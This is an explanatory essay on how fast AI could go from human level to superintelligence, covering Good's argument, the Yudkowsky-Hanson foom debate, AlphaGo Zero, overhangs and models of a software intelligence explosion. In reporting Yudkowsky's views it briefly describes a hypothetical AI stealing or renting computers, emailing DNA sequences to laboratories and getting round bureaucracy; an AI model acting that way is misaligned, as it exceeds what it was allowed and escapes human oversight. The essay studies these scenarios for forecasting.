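# Could AI become superhuman suddenly, or will progress be uneven and held back by the physical world?

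## What a sudden jump would mean, and what could slow it

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. How fast it happens is a separate question from when it starts. A takeoff could start next year and last for decades, or start in 2060 and be over within a month. The end point is superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. AI that does so only in some fields, as chess programs have for years, is called narrow superintelligence.

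The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the vocabulary, classified takeoffs by how long they take. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* gives his scale as decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. Much of the argument in 2026 is about timelines within the moderate range, which includes both three months and eight years.

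### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems of its day. Developers start with pretraining, in which a neural network, essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers, predicts each next fragment of an enormous body of text. After every error, an algorithm adjusts the numbers to improve the prediction. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of tests, and training strengthens whatever led to success. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by an international team, improvements increasingly come from work after pretraining, which includes letting a model use more computing power while it produces an answer. Larger pretraining runs still help.

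For each model they release, AI developers do many training runs that the public never sees. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three developers spent on computing for research and development with what it cost to train their released models. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's total of about $5 billion in 2024, 12.3% of the total at the Chinese company Z.ai, and 22.6% at MiniMax, also a Chinese company. The rest went to work such as testing ideas at various scales, generating training data, and training models that were never released. Three companies are a small sample, and the figures measure dollars rather than calculations, but final runs took a minority of the spending at all three companies, which differ greatly in size.

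Experiment compute is the computing power used to test ideas. It matters for takeoff because AI could do the work of a million more researchers at a laboratory without adding any chips to run their tests on.

### Good's argument and its missing rates

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good described how machines might speed up their own improvement. Suppose that a machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good wrote that there would then be an "intelligence explosion" and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

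The steps look sound, but the argument contains no rates of improvement. Even if a machine designs better than any human, each improvement might take ten times the effort of the last. Each round would then take longer, and the explosion would die out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who has long argued that takeoff would be fast, examined these missing rates in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and called the matter an open problem.

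Good also started from a strong assumption, a machine better than everyone at everything. The version people discuss today requires only an AI that is good at AI research. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) describes an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. Its authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief scientist of OpenAI. AI has begun to help develop AI, at least a little. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that in August 2026 AI completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

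This could happen without a single triggering event. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a coding assistant that does 1% of the work of building the next AI, which slightly shortens the product cycle. A later one might do 5% or 50%, and an AI that can do whatever people do could take on all of it. The GovAI paper calls an explosion far from certain. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, lists the obstacles the paper concedes: limited computing power, work that resists automation, diminishing returns, and training runs that take a long time.

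*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, divides recent growth in AI into three factors. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, developers spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third. Multiplied together and rounded down, these factors give a tenfold gain per year. Only the algorithms can keep improving on a roughly fixed stock of chips. A software intelligence explosion is one driven by better algorithms, training methods and data alone. In principle it could be the fastest kind, because it wouldn't have to wait for new factories.

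The word "explosion" is used for several kinds of growth. In exponential growth, the doubling time stays the same. In hyperbolic growth, it shrinks so quickly that the curve would reach infinity on a definite date, though Genewein and colleagues note that in finite systems, frictions typically turn such curves into S-curves long before then. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, draws attention to a neglected class in between, which grows faster than any exponential but has no such date. Which kind occurs depends on the generation time, the time it takes to get from one AI to the improved AI it helps to build. If every generation takes six months, only two fit into a year, however large the gains. If the first takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into a year. A step that no one can shorten, such as a training run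 with a minimum length, therefore rules out reaching infinity on a definite date but still allows very steep growth.

### A jump and a steep climb

A discontinuity, or sudden jump, is a gain that arrives at once but would have taken many years at the earlier rate of progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across the ordinary range of mental work.) On one long-running rating list of chess programs, 2007 brought a jump equal to a bit over five years of progress. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare in the history of technology. AI Impacts had verified around five, though its search was unfinished and excluded cases where a measure rises above zero for the first time.

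That record is a reason to doubt jumps, but a much weaker reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. As AI Impacts grants, a feedback loop in which each step comes only slightly faster than the last is not strictly a discontinuity. The distinction might not matter to people living through an explosion, but it should matter to forecasters, because a steep climb produces earlier, weaker systems that they can measure, and a jump may not.

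In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed using world economic output to judge whether AI takeoff is slow or fast. He calls takeoff slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. (Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.) Even a "slow" takeoff would be extraordinarily fast, since doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. At a more familiar 3%, doubling takes 23 years. AI Impacts examined historical estimates of world output and found only two apparent cases in which growth sped up too abruptly to count as slow in this sense, one between 4,000 and 3,000 BC and a less certain one around the beginnings of agriculture. Estimates for such remote times are thin, so perhaps the safest conclusion is that modern history contains no example.

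The word "slow" has caused much confusion. The LessWrong essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* points out that Christiano uses it to mean smooth, and that a smooth takeoff could well reach superintelligence sooner, because useful AI would help develop it along the way.

The economic yardstick is also flawed because it can classify smooth growth as a fast takeoff, as another LessWrong essay, *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, shows. Suppose that AI output simply adds to human output and grows smoothly, tenfold every year. When AI produces an eighth as much as people do, the economy is only 12.5% larger than it would be without AI. A year later, the economy has doubled. No four-year doubling came first, so this takeoff counts as fast even though the technology never jumped. A commenter on the essay, evidently Christiano, calculated that the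 takeoff would count as slow if AI output grew less than about threefold a year. He put the chance of a "fast" takeoff by his own test at 40–50%, up from an earlier 30%, but most of that probability was for cases close to the boundary, and he gave outright leaps less than 10%.

Yudkowsky accepts the test but doesn't expect it to be met. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate, he predicts that economic growth will stay on its ordinary trend until a sufficiently powerful AI abruptly ends the world. Someone who shares his view would therefore not treat ordinary growth figures as evidence that takeoff is far off, though others would.

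### Three claims that travel together

People who say that AI will "take off" in a year or two are usually making three claims. The first is self-acceleration, meaning that AI research done by AI speeds itself up. The second is generality, meaning that the resulting ability extends to medicine, engineering, politics and everything else. The third is physical change, meaning that this ability quickly changes the physical world. Each claim could be true without the next. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to drive a century of technological progress within a few years, but they also discuss the technology and industrial explosions under separate headings from the intelligence explosion.

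*When AI Builds AI* (2026), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports no consensus among experts on whether automating AI research will make progress accelerate or plateau. It adds that new data may not resolve the disagreement, because the camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

An AI that can speed up its own development would not necessarily become capable in every field, because AI research is unusually well suited to AI. Dong Jing, describing the GovAI paper for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn (2026), explains that code runs at once, results come back quickly, and automatic scores show whether a change helped. Work in chemistry, biology and manufacturing involves much more waiting for physical processes. Success in AI research is some evidence that AI could succeed in these fields too, but how much is one of the main things in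 dispute.

Today's AI systems don't improve evenly. Their abilities show jaggedness, meaning that they are superhuman at some tasks and weak at others that people find no harder. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* called performance "jagged", with leading systems still failing at some seemingly simple tasks. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* mentions counting objects and reasoning about physical space, though these examples may date quickly. AI's strongest abilities have improved a great deal since then. Genewein and colleagues report that AI recently found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted repairs, and translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

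Jaggedness may mean that superintelligence arrives in some areas before others, with no single date. But AI Impacts describes an argument that jaggedness could also cause sudden jumps. To replace a person at a whole job, a system must be good enough at every part of it, and by the time its weakest skill is good enough, the others may be far beyond human level. For example, a self-driving car that is safe enough for the road might be vastly better than any driver at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety would jump when such cars came into use. AI Impacts doubts that this happens often, since a new technology usually takes over a job piece by piece.

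### Two gates

Critics of a fast takeoff often say that "the real world is slow". That phrase covers two obstacles, which stand at different points.

The learning gate concerns interaction-dependent knowledge, which an AI can gain only by acting in the world and observing the result. Plausible examples are whether a new molecule poisons the liver, or how a rival firm will respond to a price cut. An AI that lacks this knowledge is not superintelligent in that field, however fast it thinks. The delay depends partly on sample efficiency, which is how little data or practice a learner needs to acquire a skill. AI research has a learning gate too, since nobody can tell by thought alone which ideas will work at scale, but testing them takes experiment compute rather than months in a wet laboratory.

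The effects gate concerns the time between knowing what to do and having done it. Concrete has to cure and regulators have to read the file. Yudkowsky offers a good example, although he draws a very different moral from it: people can already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would hardly bring the injection any closer. (His moral is that the economy stays on trend until some AI is able to get round the bureaucracy.)

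A clinical trial belongs to both gates, learning whether a treatment works and putting it into use, which is partly why people confuse them. If an oracle could instantly and truthfully answer every question about a new vaccine, we would have nothing left to learn from a trial, but people would still have to license the vaccine, fill the vials and give the injections.

How much warning people get depends on which gate holds. If the learning gate holds, superintelligence will come late in many fields, through activity that outsiders can watch. If only the effects gate holds, a company might have a superintelligence in its data centre while daily life outside looks unchanged. We can't tell which is the case from forecasts of computing power alone. Genewein and colleagues say that the interfaces through which AI acts on the world will matter greatly, but they don't cover robotics.

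### Four positions

Those who expect a sudden jump, especially Yudkowsky, think that AI will at some point discover a way of thinking that generalises very widely. They expect its capabilities to then increase suddenly, with little warning in economic data.

Others expect AI to go from human level to superintelligence within months or a few years through continuous progress, without needing a sudden leap. They think AI will speed up AI research, mostly through better software, and that the improved AI will then speed it up further.

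A third camp accepts that AI may soon automate AI research but denies that general superintelligence would follow. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that superhuman skill in other domains will depend largely on deploying AI in the real world and collecting data there.

The remaining position is about AI's effects. Its holders can accept that AI becomes superintelligent quickly and still expect the time needed for experiments, construction, manufacturing and permission to determine how fast the world changes.

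## The case for a sudden jump

Yudkowsky calls a sudden jump "foom". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later scoring of his predictions, quotes him defining it as a fast, local increase in capability, over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", that leaves one AI far smarter than anything else. By "local" he means that it happens inside a single project while the rest of the world continues much as before. He defended this view against the economist Robin Hanson in blog posts in late 2008, later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

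### Returns on reinvested thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) starts from the first nuclear reactor to work out the rates missing from Good's argument. A neutron can split a uranium atom, releasing more neutrons that can split more atoms. Physicists write k for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below one and grows exponentially if k is above one.

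In Chicago in December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team raised k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, to 1.0006. The neutron count doubled every two minutes until they shut the reactor down after 28 minutes. The growth was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late, from the decay of fission fragments. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a feedback loop therefore depends on both the size of the return and how soon it arrives.

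Yudkowsky asks what the equivalent of k would be for an AI that puts its gains back into improving itself. One possibility is that self-improvement fizzles out. Suppose the easy discoveries run out, so that w units of mental work yield an improvement of only log(w). With natural logarithms and w = 1,000, the first round yields 6.908. Adding that to the work and trying again yields 6.915, and later rounds barely raise the figure. Another possibility is a k slightly above one, as in the world economy, where people have reinvested their gains for centuries and got fairly steady exponential growth. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, though Hanson still expected AI to shorten the economy's doubling time to between a month and a year.

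He himself thinks k will be well above one and the returns will come quickly. An AI could rewrite its own code, or rent or steal existing computers, without waiting for a new chip factory. It would also have good reason to prefer quick gains. An investment that returns 0.1% an hour grows about 6,300-fold in a year if the gains are reinvested, far more than one that returns a hundredfold after twelve months.

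Yudkowsky argues that an AI improving itself would get much better returns than people do. People have used the gains from farming, science and computing to improve nearly everything except their own brains, which they can't enlarge, speed up or rewire to think differently. He also sees plenty of room for improvement, since most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

He also predicts that self-improving systems will either get stuck without outside help or break through, with only a narrow range in between where they improve slowly and steadily. This is a risky prediction, and AI's growing share of the research at Anthropic seems to count against it. But people still supervise that work and supply the chips, so it isn't a clean test.

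Yudkowsky imagined an AI that gets around the slow physical world by predicting how proteins fold, emailing DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, and building molecular machines from the proteins they make. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since made accurate protein structure prediction routine, but no such machines have followed. AlphaFold is a narrow tool that doesn't make plans, though, so this is stronger evidence against the idea that structure prediction was the main obstacle than against a sudden jump.

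### From chimpanzees to people

The best-known evidence for a large k comes from human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees diverged only a few million years ago, and a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet only humans have travelled to the Moon. Evolution produced this difference through blind trial and error, and each further step does not seem to have taken ten times as long as the last. Yudkowsky argues that the fossil record should look different if intelligence had sharply diminishing returns.

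He supports this with an argument about energy. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's supply. If extra thinking were worth little, a mutation that let the brain do the same thinking with less energy should have led natural selection to favour smaller brains that used less. Brains grew instead, so the benefits of extra thinking must have outweighed the energy it required. Natural selection applied a steady pressure, but an AI that redesigned itself would get better at doing so as it became smarter. With the same returns to extra thinking, its intelligence would grow ever faster.

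This evidence indicates the direction of the effect but not its size. Yudkowsky admits that the fourfold growth in brain size is little help in estimating how much an AI would gain from more hardware. Selection for intelligence may also have strengthened as brains grew, which could have hidden some diminishing returns.

Hanson objects that people's great advantage over chimpanzees came from being able to pass on what they learn. No single brain invented nuclear weapons, for example. If language was a threshold that a species crosses once, an AI trained on human writing has already crossed it and can't make the same gain again. Yudkowsky replies that we may be only 1% of the way across, since people can't copy a skill directly from one head to another or make a thousand duplicates of Einstein. He concedes that the first 1% might be worth more than the other 99%, but he finds it very hard to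 believe that we have already crossed every big threshold.

Christiano and AI Impacts give a different answer. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not engineering, and by that standard early humans may not have been such a leap. If it had selected for technological ability all along, creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains might have had a weaker version of human abilities. AI companies do select for useful abilities all along, because customers pay for them, so we should expect to see the weaker versions first. Richard Ngo criticises Christiano's answer in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, but he calls the arguments speculative and moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff after working through them. The chimpanzee case shows that a modest change in design can produce an enormous change in ability, but it doesn't show that competing developers would skip all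 the designs in between.

### Thousands of small insights

In the 2008 debate, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that secretly uses its tools to improve its tools until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding. Engelbart had the key insights decades early, but good tools also need what Hanson calls "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

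Hanson doubts that a small project could improve software faster than everyone else put together. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes his description of this scenario, in which a small team with tiny resources finds one big innovation in software architecture and applies it to its AI. In his years as an AI researcher, Hanson never saw the choice of architecture matter that much. He thinks a mind that is good at many things needs many good parts, and that someone has to improve each of them.

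Yudkowsky replies that Engelbart's loop wasn't recursive enough. Better tools made the team somewhat more productive, but the same human brains still did the inventing.

They also disagreed about whether a leader could stay ahead. Knowledge usually spreads, which is why poorer countries can grow quickly by importing ideas that richer ones have already developed. But chimpanzees couldn't import human genes, and Yudkowsky thought that AI projects might be similarly unable to use each other's improvements. In that case, a rival only seven days behind could end up with far less advanced technology. He conceded, though, that open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared ideas.

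Large language models provide some evidence for both Yudkowsky's and Hanson's views. They use a fairly simple design that works across many fields, and Yudkowsky has said that reality turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than his own was. But they improved mostly through more computing and much human labour, at several companies at once, which favours Hanson. Yudkowsky has also acknowledged that AI might now spend a while at interesting levels short of superintelligence before any foom begins. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judges that Hanson's incidental predictions did a little better.

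### AlphaGo Zero

The clearest example of a fast rise to superhuman skill is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind announced in October 2017. It learned without studying human games, using a method that Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. A neural network takes the board position as input and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, a search procedure uses the network to explore 1,600 lines of play, and it usually finds a better move than the network's top-rated one. The program plays both sides until the game ends. Training then adjusts the network to predict the moves the search rated highest and the player who won. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

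AlphaGo Zero began with random moves. In three days it played 4.9 million games against itself, about nineteen a second. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games and beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master, which had learned partly from human games, had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

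For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained an identical network on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day.

Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, he pointed out that a single laboratory, DeepMind, had discarded centuries of accumulated human knowledge and built a stronger player with a simpler design than before. The program hadn't redesigned itself, so rapid gains may not need self-improvement. Hanson replied that computer science already had simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. He still expected broad ability to need complicated combinations of many such tools.

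Such speed was possible because AlphaGo Zero had the exact rules of Go, so it could work out the position after any sequence of moves and score every finished game with certainty. Each game was an experiment that required very few resources, and the program could run nineteen a second, which is impossible with drug trials.

Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system, and he anticipated this defence. He wrote that the world may contain facts that are hard to learn even for a mind that can get through centuries of human-style learning in three days. He thinks relying on this is dangerous, partly because he expects a fast thinker to infer a great deal, perhaps even physics, from very little data. But Go involves no knowledge that can only be gained by interacting with the outside world, so we can't use AlphaGo Zero to estimate how much of that knowledge there is elsewhere.

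There was no jump within the three days either. Silver and Hassabis (2017) report in *AlphaGo Zero* that each round of training made the program slightly better and that the learning curve was smooth. Anyone testing it every few hours would have seen it improve, but would have had very little time to respond. The three days also don't include the years people spent on earlier versions before they found a method that could learn so fast.

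### Resources already in place

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treats the speed of a takeoff as the effort going into improving the AI divided by how hard it is to improve. He uses the idea of an overhang to explain how that difficulty could suddenly fall. Suppose everything needed for a human-level AI exists except one piece of software. While researchers look for it, other people keep building chips for other purposes. When the researchers find it, there may already be enough computing power to run a million copies, or one copy much faster than a person thinks. An AI that learns to read well might likewise absorb a library's worth of existing text at once.

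AI Impacts reasonably replies that nearly all software can spread like this. A new audio player can reach millions of computers within days without causing a sudden jump, because it replaces one that was only slightly worse. Existing hardware therefore seems to amplify a jump that has some other cause, and can't easily produce one alone. If adding chips gave outsized gains, developers would presumably have added them already. An overhang today would need a new method that gets far more out of the same chips.

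### Byrnes's brain-like AI

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that language models will never become superintelligent, however much computing and engineering people put into them. He expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the one the brain uses. His evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human cortex, a sheet of roughly 100 million similar units whose workings nobody yet understands. The cortex's basic design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, yet that design, unchanged, has let people develop farming, science and rockets, and lets them learn to steer an unfamiliar robot within hours.

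He guesses that a single gaming graphics card might be enough to run a human-level AI at human speed, and even to train it from scratch. Once the new approach is doing anything impressive, he expects superintelligence to take zero to thirty more person-years of work. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, puts the same gap at millions of person-years of research. In calendar time, he thinks the gap might be two years at most, and possibly zero if one training run passes both points.

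The case for a sudden jump rests on a difference in how two kinds of AI learn. A language model gets most of its ability by imitating human text, so it becomes useful early, while it still has a lot of room to improve. Byrnes's brain-like AI would have to work everything out for itself, as AlphaGo Zero did, and would show little ability for most of its development. Nearly all of the work would go into getting it to the level of a capable person. Improving it further would mostly take more training, then making it larger and faster and running more copies. The jump might therefore come without a weaker product being sold first or any unusual economic growth beforehand. Self-improvement could shorten the process, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

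Christiano would say that size, speed and copying can all make up for an AI's weaknesses before it reaches human level, so they should produce useful weaker systems first. Byrnes responds that a smooth takeoff needs some bottleneck that lets an AI do impressive things but keeps it from superintelligence, even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't think of one, though experience in the physical world is an obvious candidate. He accepts that a new superintelligence wouldn't know everything, but he expects it to learn a new field in days, which is easier to believe of fields where the answers are already written down.

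Byrnes's estimate of the computing needed rests on his opinions about what the brain computes, and no experiment has confirmed the estimate. His view that language models will remain research aids, in roughly the same category as a programming library, looks weaker than it did. In November 2026 Understanding AI reported, in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, that Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Byrnes had used that problem to show that an important discovery can resist years of effort. Proofs are like Go in that a computer can check them exactly, so the result doesn't show that language models can do everything. Still, it makes them more likely to find any new approach themselves, or to reach superintelligence before one does.

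### How often technologies jump

Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with a lot of money at stake, though he can think of a few, such as wheels on suitcases and perhaps the nuclear chain reaction. An early, unfinished count by AI Impacts had suggested much the same. Its 2020 survey of nearly forty technological trends found ten events that each clearly delivered more than a century's progress at the previous rate in one jump, including the first transatlantic telegraph and the first nuclear weapons. But AI Impacts chose many of the trends because somebody already suspected a jump, so ten in forty is too high a rate for technology in general. On this evidence, a sudden jump in AI is possible but unlikely by default, and people who expect one need a specific reason, such as Byrnes's.

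For a while, language models seemed to offer direct evidence of sudden jumps. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which small models lacked and larger ones suddenly had. A year later Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the models.

A model can improve steadily at a task yet seem to gain the ability suddenly if researchers count only perfect answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets each digit right independently. As its accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, its chance of a completely correct answer rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit on arithmetic, the apparent jump became a smooth curve.

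That weakened the claim that abilities appear without warning, though perhaps less than it first seemed. Someone who needs the right total has little use for four correct digits out of five, so steady progress can still make an AI useful quite suddenly. Progress can also speed up. METR, which evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the prediction error of OpenAI's base models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown instead.

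## The case for a fast explosion driven by software

Progress could also become extremely fast without any sudden jump. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue for this in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They imagine that AI can do all the work of the researchers and engineers at an AI company, and that the company then never gets another chip. They think it's decently likely that progress would keep accelerating rather than fizzle out, though they aren't confident either way. Each step would be the kind of improvement that AI companies already make, but the steps would come faster. The *AI 2027* scenario describes a similar takeoff.

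### Better software on the same chips

"Software" here includes algorithms, training methods, data, the design of the neural network, prompts, and scaffolding. Scaffolding is the code around a model that lets it use tools or divide a job among several copies of itself.

Software improvements have greatly increased how much AI developers can do with each chip. OpenAI found that the computing needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. For language models, the research group Epoch AI estimated that it halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. The price of running a language model of a given quality has fallen even faster, halving about every 3.6 months from late 2021, but this is partly due to cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. Eth and Davidson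 estimate that efficiency doubles roughly every six months, or grows fourfold a year, which is a little faster than the threefold yearly gain that Google DeepMind's researchers estimate.

A developer can use such a gain to run the same model with less computing, or to train a more capable one with the same amount. Eth and Davidson think the new capabilities have mattered much more than the savings. GPT-4, which offered new capabilities, excited developers more than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which made existing ones cheaper. But nobody has a good way to count new capabilities, so the available estimates mostly measure efficiency.

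### From a trained model to a workforce

Training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so when a company finishes a training run, it can use the same chips to run many copies. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the chips needed to train a frontier model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second, and they expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. By comparison, perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide do AI software research of some sort, and most of them don't work on the most capable systems.

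The first copies might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect efficiency gains to shorten this thinking time soon afterwards. As a rough estimate, they suggest that the extra labour might cut the doubling time of software from six months to one or two.

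That speed-up comes from replacing a small workforce with a very large one, and it could happen only once. Continued acceleration then depends on whether the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding further improvements. A feedback loop alone doesn't guarantee this. GovAI points out that chip design already has such a loop, since better chips have long powered better tools for designing chips.

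### The condition for acceleration

Eth and Davidson illustrate the race with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Suppose two papers are enough to double its efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs will need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, four AIs will need four and a half months, so progress is slowing down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs will finish in a month and a half, and later doublings will come faster still if the work keeps growing at that rate. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last.

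The same idea can be written as S = I^r (in suitable units), where S is the level of software, I is the total research effort so far, and r, the returns to research, is the number of times S doubles each time I doubles. If the supply of chips is fixed and AI does all the research, the effective workforce grows in proportion to the level of software, so research effort accumulates at a rate equal to S.

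For S to double, I must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling of S takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But the workforce supplying that effort has also doubled, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the last.

If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, so software improves exponentially. At r = 1.25, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before. If the first takes three months, the next three take about 2.6, 2.3 and 2.0 months. At r = 0.8, each takes about 1.19 times as long as the one before, so the next three take about 3.6, 4.2 and 5.0 months. The table shows how many times better the software would be than at the start.

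| Returns to research (r) | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.6 times | 9.5 times | 21 times |
| 1 | 4 times | 16 times | 64 times |
| 1.25 | 4.5 times | 38 times | 1,800 times |

After six months, these paths would be hard to tell apart with any realistic measurement. After eighteen months, the highest is almost ninety times as high as the lowest. Mathematically, the r = 1.25 path reaches infinity after about 23 months.

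Eth and Davidson call the r = 0.8 path a "fizzle", but the word is misleading because this path could still be a fast takeoff for a year or so. It gives a gain of nearly tenfold in the first year, about as much as AI now gains in a year from all sources combined, and this would happen when AI could already do all AI research.

### How large is r?

While people still do most of the work, researchers can estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast total research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson give a very rough example from computer science in general. The median family of algorithms improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the number of people in programming jobs or graduating in computer science grew by about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4, an estimate they say to treat with particular caution.

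Epoch AI did a more careful analysis of image recognition, measuring effort by the number of researchers in the field. Its median estimate of r was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve satisfiability problems, a type of logic puzzle. Most of these are above 1, but none is for language models. For language models, Eth and Davidson mention only a preliminary internal analysis at Epoch, which suggested that r was at least as high as for image recognition.

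They then adjust the figures. Better training algorithms, better scaffolding and faster ways of running a model multiply each other's benefits, which might double r. Counting new capabilities as well as efficiency might double it again. This brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. But past researchers had more computing power every year, which let them run more experiments and find easy improvements at scales nobody had tried before. With fixed chips, Eth and Davidson reduce the guess to between 0.5 and 2. (Researchers disagree about whether a fixed supply of experiment compute would block the loop altogether.)

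If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and if it is 2, each takes about 0.71 times as long. The adjustments rest on judgement, and any one of them could move Epoch's estimate of 1.4 across the threshold or far away from it. So the historical data make a software explosion plausible but don't show that it is likely. Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill seem to take a similar view in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), where they put the chance that the software loop alone would produce accelerating progress at about 50%. They cite a separate estimate of 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

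r will not stay the same either, because any fixed set of chips has some best possible software, and r must fall to zero as AI approaches it. Forethought guesses that training could become about a trillion times more efficient, or some forty doublings. The first AI to match top human experts might need 100,000 times as much computation to train as a person uses in growing up, so matching the brain's efficiency would supply a factor of 100,000. The other factor of ten million comes from people's guesses about improvements beyond the brain. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models these limits. One of its authors explains in a comment that he got the estimates by interviewing people about how large the gains could be, and concedes that the real uncertainty is much wider than the model's range.

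If the ceiling is far away, r stays above 1 for longer. For the same reason, Eth and Davidson think an explosion is more likely if AI research is automated soon, before people have used up the easier improvements.

Data could run short too. Developers now improve their training data partly by paying experts to demonstrate good work, but nobody can demonstrate work better than the best humans can do. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AI would have to produce better data itself, which would slow the explosion but not stop it.

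### More researchers or better ones

The formula treats better software as equivalent to more researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that this implies, implausibly, that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Making an AI more efficient doesn't help with tasks it can't do, so the paper separately models the share of AI research tasks that AI can do and how much research it gets from each unit of computing on those tasks.

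Ord notices the same gap but draws a more worrying conclusion. He says that this type of model describes an explosion of labour, in which the number of AI researchers keeps growing but their quality stays the same. AI could also work on making itself more intelligent, and would presumably do so whenever that was more effective, so the model may be something of a lower bound.

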